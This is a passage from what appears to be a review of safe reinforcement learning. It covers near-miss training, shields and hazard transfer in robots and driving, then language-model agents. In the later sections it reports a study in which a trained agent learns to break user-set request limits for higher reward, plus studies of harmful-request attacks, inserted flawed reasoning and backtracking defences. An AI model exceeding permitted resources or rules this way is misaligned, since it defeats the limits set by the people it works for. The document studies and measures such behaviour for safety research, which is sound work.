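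He and colleagues also tested a shield that looked ahead using the game's own program instead of a learned model. In the grid world, the agent with this shield had no violations in training or testing. However, its world model's ten-step predictions were less accurate than those of the agent with the learned shield. The researchers suggest that the agent had difficulty representing unsafe states because it had never entered one. The evidence is a visual comparison of a single sequence, but it fits the coverage gap described earlier.

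Imagined experience can therefore help an agent learn more from a few real accidents, but it can't easily replace the first ones. Designers who already know where the hazard is can generate examples themselves, as with the synthetic near-collisions labelled by a shield. A learned world model has to learn where the edge is before it can predict a fall, and if it puts the edge in the wrong place, the agent practises in a simulated warehouse that doesn't match the real one.

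### Practice in near-accidents

In a simulator, designers can instead make dangerous situations common enough that the agent experiences accidents that would otherwise be rare. If every pass of the shortcut began with a slip, the chance of a hundred passes without a crash would drop from 37% to about 0.003%. The agent could then learn the risk of a slip from an ordinary crash penalty, although the designers would still need to know how rarely slips occur in normal operation.

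*Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) presents five near-accident driving situations. In one, the agent turns left while a truck hides an oncoming car. In another, the car ahead brakes abruptly. The other car behaved dangerously in half of the episodes, and in the rest it was absent or couldn't collide with the agent.

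They chose these situations because a small change can require a completely different action. The agent should turn if the oncoming car is slow, but stop if the car is slightly faster. A neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar states, so what it learns from one near-miss may be wrong for the next. To address this, they trained one driving policy on timid demonstrations and another on aggressive ones, then used reinforcement learning to train a third policy to switch between them. The switching policy received a small penalty for every time step and a very large one for a collision, but no extra penalty for a near-miss.

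In 100 test runs per situation, the switching policy collided less often than the aggressive policy, a policy that imitated both kinds of demonstration, and random switching. It collided about as often as the timid policy but finished sooner. A plot of its choices shows that it mostly drove timidly where a collision was possible and aggressively elsewhere. Evidently, the policy could learn without near-misses being marked when collisions were frequent enough to provide the signal. The results support the switching method, but they don't show how much the near-accidents themselves contributed, because Cao and colleagues developed every policy in the same situations and did not train one on ordinary traffic alone.

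### An experiment that would isolate the near-miss

None of these studies compares agents that experienced only near-misses with otherwise identical agents that experienced violations. The fear models and safety critics need examples of both near-misses and violations, and the takeover methods give both the same label. The pavement experiment by Sanchez and colleagues comes closest to comparing exposure to near-misses with no exposure, but the designers supplied its examples and its agents could still walk into the road.

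A simulator would allow a cleaner comparison. Whenever the warehouse robot slips, researchers could control whether it regains traction or falls. Four groups of robots would then have the same kinds of experience up to the slip and differ only in what happens next.

| | The robot always recovers | The robot always falls |
|---|---|---|
| **The slip costs points** | Marked near-misses | Punished violations |
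| **The slip costs nothing** | Unmarked near-misses | Unpunished violations |

To keep the groups comparable, the program should end every episode shortly after the slip and give both groups in each row the same total reward. Otherwise a recovered robot would also collect the reward for finishing its trip, and that alone could change what it learns. A fifth group would get the same amount of training with no slips. The researchers would then freeze the policies and run them on an ordinary floor without a shield, measuring falls and completed trips.

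If the two groups in the top row fell equally often, labelled near-misses could replace real falls in training. If the group with labelled near-misses fell more often, robots must learn something from falling that they don't learn from the label. Some tests should start with the robot already beside the edge, because it may have learned to stay away from the edge without learning how to get back from it.

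The experiment would need many training runs, because identically trained groups can differ widely by chance, as they did in the spacecraft study. It would also need a second version in which recovery depends on the robot's steering. In the first version, the floor determines whether the robot survives, so survival is a matter of luck and the robot cannot learn which action would have saved it.

Finally, the researchers should vary the penalty for a slip. Penalizing a slip as heavily as a fall would test whether near-misses can teach avoidance at all. A penalty one tenth as large, matched to the true risk, would test whether the robot can learn to avoid the dangerous shortcut and still use a ramp where slips are harmless.

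## Whether learned avoidance transfers to new settings

A robot that has learned to avoid one loading dock may later have to work in another warehouse, make different deliveries or drive on a wet floor. Designers want it to stay cautious in all of these cases, especially if it learned about danger in a simulator, where its mistakes were harmless. Whether it stays cautious depends on what changes and on whether the policy itself or a separate component learned to avoid the hazard.

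### Four kinds of change

| What changes | What the learner must have represented |
|---|---|
| The task, with the same hazard | The danger of an action, separately from the old task's reward |
| The layout or number of hazards | The position of each hazard relative to the agent |
| The dynamics, including a move from simulation to the real world | How the agent's actions lead to the hazard |
| The kind of hazard | What makes an outcome harmful |

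An ordinary value estimate is of limited use when the task changes because it combines danger and reward in one number. The ramp described earlier, with a 2% chance of a fall and 12 points for a successful trip, has a value of about 9.8. If the next job earns only 2 points, the ramp's value is 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.04, and the robot would do better to stay where it is. It can't work this out from 9.8 alone, but it could if it had stored the 2% risk separately.

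Learned avoidance can fail in a new layout if the policy relies on map coordinates. A robot that has learned to turn at the 12-metre mark will drive over an edge at 9 metres. A policy that uses the measured distance to the edge avoids this problem, but it can still fail when there are additional hazards, because backing away from one edge may take the robot over another.

Even if the robot measures its distance to an edge correctly, it can misjudge when to brake if the dynamics have changed. Suppose it drives at 1 metre per second and starts braking half a metre from the edge. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared on a dry floor, it stops within 25 centimetres. If it slows at only 0.5 metres per second squared on a wet floor, it needs a metre to stop and goes over. To stay safe, it would have to keep a wider margin than it needed in training or estimate the floor's grip from its own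 movement.

None of this helps the robot avoid a forklift if it has only trained near edges. To do so, it would need more general knowledge, such as the ability to predict which objects its actions will cause to fall, break or collide.

### A new task with the same hazard

In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) trained a simulated robot in Safety Gym, a collection of navigation tasks from OpenAI. The hazards are circular zones on the floor, and every step inside one counts as a violation. Sixteen sensors measure how close the hazards are in each direction, so the robot already observes hazards relative to its own position.

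The training had three stages:

1. A policy learned to reach a goal in an area without hazards.
2. Grbic and Risi froze this policy and added 24 hazards. A second network, the *instinct network*, learned to correct the policy's actions. Violations were acceptable at this stage.
3. A new, untrained policy learned a different task while the instinct network, now fixed, corrected its actions.

The instinct network receives the observations and the policy's proposed action. It outputs its own action and a number m between 0 and 1, and the robot executes

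m × (policy's action) + (1 − m) × (instinct network's action)

If the policy outputs 0.1 (forwards) and the instinct network outputs −0.1 (backwards) with m at 0.2, the robot moves backwards at 0.06. In the second stage, the instinct network's reward was proportional to m times the robot's progress towards the goal, with an extra factor of −99 inside a hazard. This rewarded the network for leaving the policy's actions unchanged except near hazards.

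One of the new tasks was to press the correct one of four buttons among eight randomly placed hazards. The other was to cross a grid of 20 hazards and then push a box to a goal. Grbic and Risi also trained two kinds of agent without an instinct network. One started from scratch, and the other had already trained on the goal task with hazards.

On the button task, the agents with an instinct network had a median of 608 violations per training run of about 64,500 episodes, or roughly one per hundred episodes. Both comparison groups had substantially more violations and similar rewards. The agents with an instinct network moved more cautiously and earned slightly less for pressing buttons.

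The agents that had already trained among hazards had clearly fewer violations than those that started from scratch, which suggests that a policy alone can carry some avoidance into a new task. But these agents had also learned to steer, while an untrained agent enters hazards because it moves at random. A policy trained on the goal task without hazards would have been a useful comparison, and Grbic and Risi already had one from the first stage.

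The instinct network provided the rest of the protection. The comparison doesn't include a test without this network, so the new policies may have depended on it, as some of the spacecraft agents depended on their shields.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a safety critic, much like the one in Recovery RL, that learns to estimate how risky each action is. The agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do no harm. On the new task, it samples several actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold and picks one of the rest. If all of them are above the threshold, it takes the least risky.

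A risk estimate also depends on how the agent will act afterwards. Suppose the warehouse robot enters a ten-step passage beside the edge. An untrained policy with a 5% chance of falling at each step falls on 40% of passes, while a careful policy with a 0.1% chance falls on 1%. A critic that learned from the untrained policy would block the passage even for the careful one. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes in which it filters the actions. During practice, they also have the agent favour actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, in effect seeking out near-misses, because these actions give the critic the most information about where the boundary lies.

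The new tasks were harder versions of the practice tasks. A simulated four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second, then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning with the critic and about three times as often without it. The fall rate with the critic was 1% in a task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits. A simulated hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it least often with the critic, but an agent without the critic became better at rotating it.

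The agents without a critic had been through the same practice, so the comparison shows the benefit of keeping a separate critic but not how an agent with no earlier exposure to failure would have done. It suggests that the policy alone kept less of the protection gained from earlier falls than the policy and critic did together. The paper's safety guarantee applies only if the practice data cover every state and action the agent meets in the new task.

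In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024), a safeguard tracks which rules apply and penalizes the agent for breaking one. It doesn't block any actions, so the policy itself has to avoid the hazards. In a grid world modelled on the video game Minecraft, the first rules forbid all contact with lava and with a monster called the creeper. Later rules allow the agent to cross lava once it has collected wood and visited a workbench. The last rules also allow it to face the creeper once it has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table.

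The agent has separate values for each stage of the rules. When it enters a state at a new stage, it estimates the value of each action from the k stages before:

Q(s, new stage, a) = (1/k) Σ Γⁱ⁻¹ Q(s, i stages earlier, a)

The sum runs over i from 1 to k, and Γ is at most 1, with values below 1 giving older stages less weight. Suppose stepping into lava had a value of −10 in the previous stage and −8 in the one before, and Γ is 0.9. The action's value in the new stage then starts at (−10 − 7.2) / 2 = −8.6, so the agent avoids lava from the beginning.

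Over ten runs, agents that learned the rules in stages had fewer violations and a higher return than agents that trained only on the final rules. Ordinary agents and agents with a fear model had orders of magnitude more violations. In the shooting game ViZDoom, where agents learned from images, agents trained in stages again had the fewest violations and had the same return as ordinary agents.

Here the policy itself carried the avoidance from stage to stage, but the rules in the grid world only become looser. An agent that kept to the first rules would never break the later ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can recognize a new danger. The agents also kept receiving penalties at every stage, which makes the test easier than running a fixed policy on a new task.

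A policy can fail to transfer what it learned about avoiding a hazard to a new task. In Coursey and colleagues' study, a robot arm's violations could rise sharply when the task changed but the hazard didn't. Overall, the evidence for transfer to a new task is good when a separate component stores what was learned about danger, but only moderate when the policy itself has to store it.

### New layouts and dangerous driving scenes

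Driving policies constantly encounter new arrangements of familiar hazards, but most recorded driving is uneventful. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect of training a policy mainly on dangerous scenes. The study used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, divided into 10-second scenes.

The researchers found the dangerous scenes with a model that predicts whether an existing driving program would have a collision or near-miss in a simulation of the scene. The model was trained on about 86,000 human-labeled scenes. Each recording also contains an expert's driving, so a policy can learn from it how to handle a scene in which the program would probably have had a collision or near-miss.

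Some of their policies only imitated the recorded driving. Others combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation and maximized

expected return + λ × average log-probability of the expert's actions

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward penalized near-misses as well as collisions. The car lost points whenever it came within 1 metre of another vehicle, and the penalty grew as the gap shrank. At 40 centimetres, for example, it lost 0.6 points per step. A similar penalty applied near the edge of the road.

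The table shows results on scenes not used in training. A failure means the car collided or left the road at any point in the scene. Progress is the distance the car covered along its route, compared with the expert's. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Method and training scenes | Failures, most dangerous 1% | Failures, ordinary driving | Progress, ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
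| Imitation, all scenes | 9.7% | 4.4% | 99% |
| Imitation, most dangerous 10% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation, most dangerous 1% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 94% |
| Imitation and rewards, all scenes | 3.7% | 3.4% | 95% |
| Imitation and rewards, most dangerous 10% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |
| Imitation and rewards, most dangerous 1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 75% |

Training on the most dangerous 10% of scenes reduced failures for both imitation alone and the combined method, in dangerous scenes and in ordinary driving. The policies that only imitated had no penalty for collisions, so they must have benefited from the recorded responses. With only the most dangerous 1%, imitation alone did worse at ordinary driving than with all the data. The combined method kept the same failure rate but covered only 75% of the distance, with a large spread between runs.

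Some of the improvement in dangerous scenes may have occurred because the selected training scenes came from the same period as the dangerous test scenes, while the full training set came from a different one. This can't explain the lower failure rates in ordinary driving, but those improvements are smaller.

The combined method's safety also came with slower driving. When it trained on the most dangerous 10% of scenes instead of all of them, its progress fell from 95% to 88%, and a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something. But slower policies weren't always safer. Those trained with rewards alone covered only 71% to 78% of the distance and failed more often in ordinary driving than the combined policies. In one scene, such a policy slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress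 made the combined policy cover significantly more distance without making it much less safe.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced the penalty for closeness with a flat penalty of 1 point for each failure. The penalty for closeness led to fewer failures. This supports penalizing near-misses, although the two penalties also differed in size.

The simulated traffic was easier than real traffic because other road users repeated their recorded movements and never reacted to the car in unexpected ways, but it was harder because they didn't brake for the car. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of an imitation method that also trained in simulation. Another road user hit the car because the car had departed from the recording in 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of the imitation method's.

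These results are good evidence that a policy can avoid familiar hazards in new layouts. The CBF-RL agents also avoided them without a shield, and the distilled policies transferred from teams of three robots to teams of up to 20. All of these policies had trained on many different layouts, while Lu and colleagues tested theirs only in the city where they had trained. Varied layouts can also make avoidance harder to learn, as they did in He and colleagues' grid world.

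### Changed dynamics and the real world

The clearest failure to transfer came in the frozen-lake experiment, where even the unshielded agents fell into holes once the ice became slippery. They had learned where the holes were, but their actions no longer had the same results as in training.

Smaller changes may do less harm. Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction under their walking robot's feet after practice and report that their method still worked. This was a single change in a simulator, with the critic on. More friction also generally means more grip, while the warehouse robot would have less grip on a wet floor.

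In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2024) add a lab stage between simulation and the real world. They train one policy to perform the task and a backup policy to keep the robot safe. In the lab stage, a shield stops unsafe actions while the robot explores. Before the robot moves to the real world, they calculate a lower limit on its expected performance and safety in environments it hasn't encountered.

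The calculation relies on *PAC-Bayes* theory, which limits how much worse a learned system can do on new cases than on its training cases. In a common form of the bound, average success in new environments is at least

success in training − √[ (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N ]

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. N is the number of training environments, and KL measures how far training has moved the policies from a distribution that the designers fixed beforehand. With 1,000 environments, a KL of 5 and a δ of 1%, the subtracted term is about 0.08. A system that succeeds in 95% of its training environments would then succeed in at least about 87% of new ones on average.

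Such a bound holds only if the new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. If all 1,000 training warehouses had dry floors, the guarantee would not cover warehouses with wet floors. Hsu and colleagues tested their method in two types of simulated indoor environment and on a four-legged robot in real indoor spaces, and reported strong generalization. Because the method includes a separate backup policy, this result is evidence for the system as a whole and doesn't show that the task policy learned to avoid hazards by itself.

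The humanoid and the small quadrotors described earlier are better evidence that the learned policy itself transfers, since both ran on real hardware without a shield. However, the quadrotors had some margin for error because they flew more slowly and their obstacles were padded.

A policy can therefore keep avoiding hazards in the real world if conditions differ only modestly from training or the designers have left enough room for error. The evidence doesn't support relying on it to do so after a large, unexpected change in dynamics. To prepare the warehouse robot for wet floors, designers would need to vary the grip in training and give the robot some way to detect it.

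### A new kind of hazard

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard on hazards that were missing from its training data. The guard is a separate model from the agent. It receives a camera image and a description of the robot's next action, and predicts whether the action is hazardous. If it predicts a hazard, it blocks the action and the robot has to plan again. The guard learned from examples labelled safe or hazardous, so it didn't need accidents or near-misses of its own.

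The language model GPT-5 proposed new hazards for this test without access to the guard's training data, and Liu and colleagues kept two of them. In one, an object sits in the gap of a drawer and falls when the robot opens the drawer. In the other, the robot pushes a door into an object in its path. Three robot-control models attempted both tasks, for 120 episodes per condition in total.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
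|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outcomes in hazardous scenes | 84.2% | 24.2% |
| Successful episodes in safe scenes | 63.3% | 55.8% |

The drop in unsafe outcomes is far too large to be chance. The drop in success of 7.5 percentage points in safe scenes amounts to nine episodes and could be chance, although success fell for all three models. The results don't show how often the robots finished the task safely in the hazardous scenes, because a robot that stops also avoids an unsafe outcome.

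It is less clear how new these hazards were. The guard's training data already included moving parts, such as a microwave door, that knock over nearby objects, so the door hazard was a new example of a familiar type. The paper therefore claims transfer only to new instances of tasks.

The guard also did better with more familiar hazards. On new examples of the hazard types it had trained on, the same three robot-control models had unsafe outcomes in about 9% of hazardous scenes with the guard and about 85% without it. The rate without the guard was almost the same in the test with the two new tasks. The guard therefore seems to protect less as hazards become less familiar, although the robot-control models had also trained differently for the new tasks.

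The guard had another advantage over an ordinary reinforcement learner because it started as a general model of images and text, which may already have contained information about falling objects and collisions. A policy that has learned only from its own near-misses at the edge of a loading dock has no comparable source of knowledge about forklifts. None of these experiments shows such a policy avoiding an entirely new kind of hazard without help, so designers who expect forklifts should include them in training.

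## Language-model agents and exposure to unsafe behaviour

A language-model agent also acts step by step, but its actions are pieces of text. It reads its instructions, writes out its reasoning and calls tools, such as a program that runs code or sends an email. Its state is all the text so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. While the warehouse robot's hazard is a place, a language-model agent's hazard is often an action that would work but that the user has forbidden, such as sending a tenth request to a paid service when the user allowed nine.

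A shield for such an agent would refuse the tenth request. A near-miss is harder to define, because the agent's plans don't physically bring it closer to anything. The nearest equivalent is a harmful line of reasoning, or a plan that the model writes down and abandons before acting on it.

### When breaking the rule pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that an agent can complete within the rules but that give a higher reward if it breaks them. In one group of tasks, the agent has to finish computing jobs before a deadline. It can process them locally or send them to an external service, and its instructions limit how many requests it may send. The service accepts requests beyond that limit, and sending them lets the agent finish more jobs.

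Before using a task, Shen ran two plans through the agent's own tools. The first met the goal within the rules, and the second broke a rule and earned more than any compliant plan could. An attempt like the second is a *profitable violation*.

The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. It learned by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

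In one run, a quarter of the 256 different training tasks rewarded violations, and in the rest the agent had permission to use the extra resources. After 128 updates with task reward alone, the agent committed profitable violations in 97.9% of attempts (47 of 48) on new computing tasks with a tight allowance, so about 64 tasks that rewarded violations were enough to produce this behaviour. On a similar task about allocating resources, the rate was 83.3%.

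A smaller share of such tasks seems to delay the violations without preventing them. Shen compared two agents at an earlier stage, after equal amounts of training. The agent that had such tasks as a quarter of its training committed profitable violations in 18.8% of computing attempts, compared with 81.3% for the agent trained without any.

Training also produced violations that the starting model hadn't shown. On nine computing tasks, the starting model never broke the allowance in 36 attempts, while the trained agent broke it in 32 of 36, even though the instructions stated the rule throughout.

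### How large the penalty must be

Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty λ from the reward of any attempt that contained a violation. For the best compliant plan to score higher than the best violating one, the penalty must satisfy

λ > V_violating − V_compliant

where the two values are the highest task rewards possible with and without a violation. If they are 1.0 and 0.7, the penalty must be above 0.3. Shen used a penalty of 1.

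The condition assumes that the training program detects every violation, as Shen's did. If it detected only one in five, the average penalty would be λ/5, so λ would have to be above 1.5 in the same example. With a penalty of 1, the agent would still gain on average from the violation. The penalty is also the same for one unauthorized request as for ten, so an agent that has already sent one gets no further penalty for sending more.

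The table compares three versions of the model on computing tasks, with 48 attempts for each level of permission. Safe completion means the agent met the task's goal without any violation.

| | Starting model | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation, tight allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Safe completion, tight allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
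| Work done, tight allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

When the instructions allowed more requests, the agent trained with the penalty used them within the rules in 93.8% of attempts and did almost as much work as the agent trained on task reward alone, so it had not simply become timid. Because it could still make forbidden requests in these tests, its avoidance of them was learned.

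The penalty was less effective once the agent had learned to break the rules. Shen took an agent already trained on task reward and continued training it with and without the penalty. On the computing tasks, the agent trained with the penalty still broke the rules in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for the agent trained without it.

GRPO may be part of the reason. If every attempt in a group contains a violation, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and cancels out when the group average is subtracted. The update then favours whichever violating attempt scored highest. Shen's 128-update run used groups of eight. If an agent violates in 92% of attempts on every task, about half of the groups of that size contain no compliant attempt, compared with almost none at the starting model's rate of 27%.

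### From one rule to another

Shen tested the agents on rules that differed increasingly from those in training. The smallest change was in the wording and size of the allowance. In 288 attempts with limited allowances, the agent trained with the penalty committed 1 profitable violation, the starting model 10 and the agent trained on task reward 135. When each account had its own limit instead of sharing a total, the counts were 3, 15 and 75 out of 96, in the same order.

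A harder test used workflows in which the rules changed while the agent was working. For example, an agent might finish writing correct software, but then the software's owner revises the validation rule and withdraws an earlier approval. The agent then needs a new test report and a new approval before it may publish. The agents had been trained only to stay within resource limits.

| Unseen tasks | Starting model | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
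|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence rules, 32 tasks | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Changing evidence rules and permissions, 32 tasks | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Evidence rules in warehouse operations | 77.1% | 52.1% | 87.5% |
| Evidence rules in financial settlement | 56.3% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Evidence rules in manufacturing | 58.3% | 35.4% | 83.3% |
| Evidence rules in public services | 27.1% | 33.3% | 45.8% |

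The figures are rates of safe completion. In the first row, training with the penalty raised the rate to 89.1%, 22 percentage points above the starting model. Training on task reward without the penalty lowered it by 14 points, to 53.1%, so the gap between the two trained versions is 36 points. In the first two rows, all three versions completed the work in every attempt, so the differences come entirely from violations.

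Transfer was weaker when the agents had trained on publishing valid test reports and then had to stay within a resource limit. On 31 new tasks, the agent trained with the penalty broke the limit in 39 of 62 attempts, the same number as the starting model, while the agent trained on task reward broke it in 46. Here the penalty mainly prevented training from making the agent worse at staying within the limit.

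Each comparison used one trained agent per condition, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. That variation was large among the spacecraft agents. The penalty did improve safe completion over the starting model in all six rows of the table, though those rows test the same agents and so are not independent.

These agents learned from actual violations. An agent that considered an extra request but decided against it received the same reward as one that had never considered it, as happens with robots when near-misses are not marked. Violations were penalised even if the agent later corrected them, so an agent that published with an outdated report and then renewed the report still received the penalty.

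No condition in the study blocked a forbidden action. It therefore shows what agents can learn from penalized violations but doesn't test shielding.

### Starting from flawed reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when this reasoning starts badly, the answer is often bad too. They gave 313 harmful requests to a model with 8 billion parameters, and 57.8% of its answers were safe. When the model had to continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, the figure fell to 45.1%. With a safer model's reasoning, it rose to 71.2%.

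RECAP trains a model to recover from flawed reasoning. For part of the training set, the program starts the model's reasoning with a flawed passage written by another model. The passage leads towards helping if the request is harmful and towards refusing if it is harmless. The model writes the rest, and its reward depends on the final answer. The program updates the model only on the text the model wrote, so the model doesn't learn to produce the flawed passage.

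When the model starts from flawed reasoning, an attempt is a near-miss if the model recovers and a violation if it follows that reasoning to a harmful answer. The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, discards a request if every attempt fails or every attempt scores well, so the model learns mainly from bad starts where some attempts recovered better than others.

The control was a model trained with the same requests and algorithm but no inserted reasoning. All figures are averages over three runs. The first three rows give the percentage of safe answers, and the last gives a helpfulness score.

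| Test of the 8-billion-parameter model | Before training | Training without bad starts | Training with bad starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, with flawed reasoning inserted | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Harmful requests in disguise | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

Training with bad starts helped most when the test also began with one, but it also made the model safer on disguised requests with no inserted reasoning. Helpfulness fell only when the model trained without bad starts. A model with 14 billion parameters showed similar safety gains, but its helpfulness on harmless requests stayed about the same under both training methods.

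Peng and colleagues also tested five attacks that had not appeared in training. Some disguised harmful requests as other kinds of work, and one used an automated search for text that would make the model comply. The smaller model gave safe answers 16% to 30% of the time before training, 52% to 71% after training without bad starts, and 79% to 88% after training with them.

When the inserted reasoning was already safe, the trained model was clearly less safe than one trained with no insertions. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model earned its reward by following the safe text and never learned to correct unsafe reasoning. A shielded robot can fail for much the same reason.

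Peng and colleagues trained a model to recover from flawed reasoning inserted at the start of its responses. The model was less safe when this was done for every harmful request in training than when it was done for only some, because it had practised recovering but not starting safely by itself. Inserting flawed starts in half of the cases gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness.

RECAP is the best evidence so far that practising recovery helps a policy in situations it hasn't encountered. It doesn't isolate the effect of near-misses, because failed attempts supplied the contrast that the algorithm requires. The tests measured written answers, so they don't show whether an agent with tools would abandon a forbidden plan.

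### Taking text back

A model can also learn to withdraw text it has already produced. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a reset marker to a model's vocabulary. When the model writes the marker, the software shows the user only what follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, so the model can take it into account when it tries again.

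In supervised fine-tuning, the first of two training stages, the model saw the beginning of an unsafe answer and learned to continue with the reset marker and a safe answer. In the second stage, it learned from pairs of answers in which the better one was labelled. An unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer ranked above the full unsafe answer. An answer that was safe from the start ranked above one that reset needlessly and then became unsafe.

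The controls were trained on the same data without resets. On 1,033 harmful prompts, the Llama-3-8B model gave unsafe answers 5.2% of the time after two stages of ordinary training and 1.5% after two stages with resets. Most of the improvement came after the second stage, when the model had learned from comparisons as well as examples of recovery. After the first stage alone, it gave unsafe answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 5.3% for its control. It used the marker on only 0.2% of the prompts after the first stage and on 49.9% after the second.

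Zhang and colleagues also made the marker much less likely during testing, which is similar to an unshielded test. The rate of unsafe answers doubled to about 3%, so the model depended partly on being able to take text back. But the rate was still below the control's 5.2%. This suggests that the model had also learned to avoid some unsafe answers in the first place, although it may still have reset occasionally.

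Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, let the model delete a chosen number of recent tokens, the short pieces of text it writes, instead of the whole answer. Another language model judges each attempt, and the reward depends on how the model handled any violation:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe answer, nothing deleted | +1 |
| Violation deleted, remaining answer safe and useful | +1 |
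| Violation deleted, remaining answer unsafe or poor | −0.2 |
| Safe text deleted unnecessarily | −0.5 |
| Violation left in the answer | −1 |

A model that writes something harmful and then removes it earns as much as one that never wrote it, so the reward encourages prevention only because recovery sometimes fails. If the model corrects itself nine times out of ten and gets −0.2 when it fails, writing something harmful first lowers its average reward by 0.12 points. Shen's penalty still applies after a successful repair.

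In one test, an attacker inserted harmful text into the middle of an answer. Across five models, the attack succeeded in 68% to 81% of cases with standard training and in 61% to 72% after ordinary reinforcement learning for safety. With the full backtracking method, it succeeded in 3% to 7%. Supervised training on examples of backtracking, without the reinforcement learning, worked about as well, at 3% to 6%.

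That result seems to conflict with the weak effect of supervised training in the earlier study. One possible reason is that Sel and colleagues' test closely resembled their supervised examples, in which a program had inserted harmful passages into good answers. In the earlier study, by contrast, the prompts required the model to detect harmful text it had begun to write itself.

### Harmful text in pretraining

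Before this training, a language model goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers often filter toxic text out of that collection. Unlike shielding, filtering limits what the model reads rather than what it does, but it raises a similar question about whether a learner can avoid something it has rarely encountered.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from the online forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained two models for each share, then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. One of these, *steering*, shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text while it writes.

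The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for text that the models wrote in response to one set of prompts.

| Later treatment | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

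Exposure alone made the model more toxic, but also made the toxicity easier to remove. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic examples forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so later treatment can target it without disturbing much else. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity were about 1 percentage point more accurate, on average, for a model trained on 25% toxic data than for one trained on none.

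The same experiments contain some contrary results. The benefit under steering shrank when the share of toxic data went above 10%, and supervised fine-tuning gained less than 2 points from the toxic data. Strong steering also reduced the ability to predict ordinary text more in the model trained with toxic data than in the clean one. In a test with 200 automatically generated attacks, strong steering reduced the attack success rate from 82% to 38.5% for the model trained with toxic data and from 80% to 46% for the clean one. The difference between the two steered rates could be chance.

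The toxicity of the forum posts may not be the cause of the result, because the models trained on them also saw more text overall, and the posts differ from web pages in other ways. The result may also not hold for much larger models. Nor may it hold for harmful knowledge, such as how to carry out an attack, because a model needs that knowledge to do the harm, whereas it can be rude without having trained on toxic data.

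The study gives limited support to the idea that exposure helps a model learn avoidance. The model was exposed to other people's writing and received no feedback on its own actions. The exposure helped only after a later treatment that marked toxic text as something to avoid.

### Replaying a model's mistakes

*PReMind* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant that sees a photograph and can look up facts about the people in it. If someone has collapsed near broken glass, for example, the assistant should give advice that fits both the scene and that person's allergies. The second phase of training repeated some cases in which the assistant had failed to use a relevant personal fact.

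On 378 requests involving acute hazards, a judging model classed 8.7% of answers as critically harmful with this replay and 6.3% in an ablation without it. The 6.3% rate was the lowest of the seven training variants, but only 39.4% of answers gave adequate advice without replay, compared with 56.9% with it. An assistant that gives less specific advice has fewer opportunities to give harmful advice, just as the slow-running robot had fewer violations.

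The versions differed by about nine harmful answers, with one training run each, so the difference could be due to chance. It is also weak evidence about near-misses, because the program selected cases for missing personal facts rather than for harm. An assistant can omit an allergy and still give safe advice. To test whether replaying dangerous cases helps, the program would have to replay harmful answers, or answers that began harmfully and then recovered.

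### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Backtracking, in which a language model deletes dangerous text before anyone reads it, protects an agent only while it is still planning or writing. After a tool call has changed something outside the conversation, such as by sending an email, the agent can at best repair the damage.

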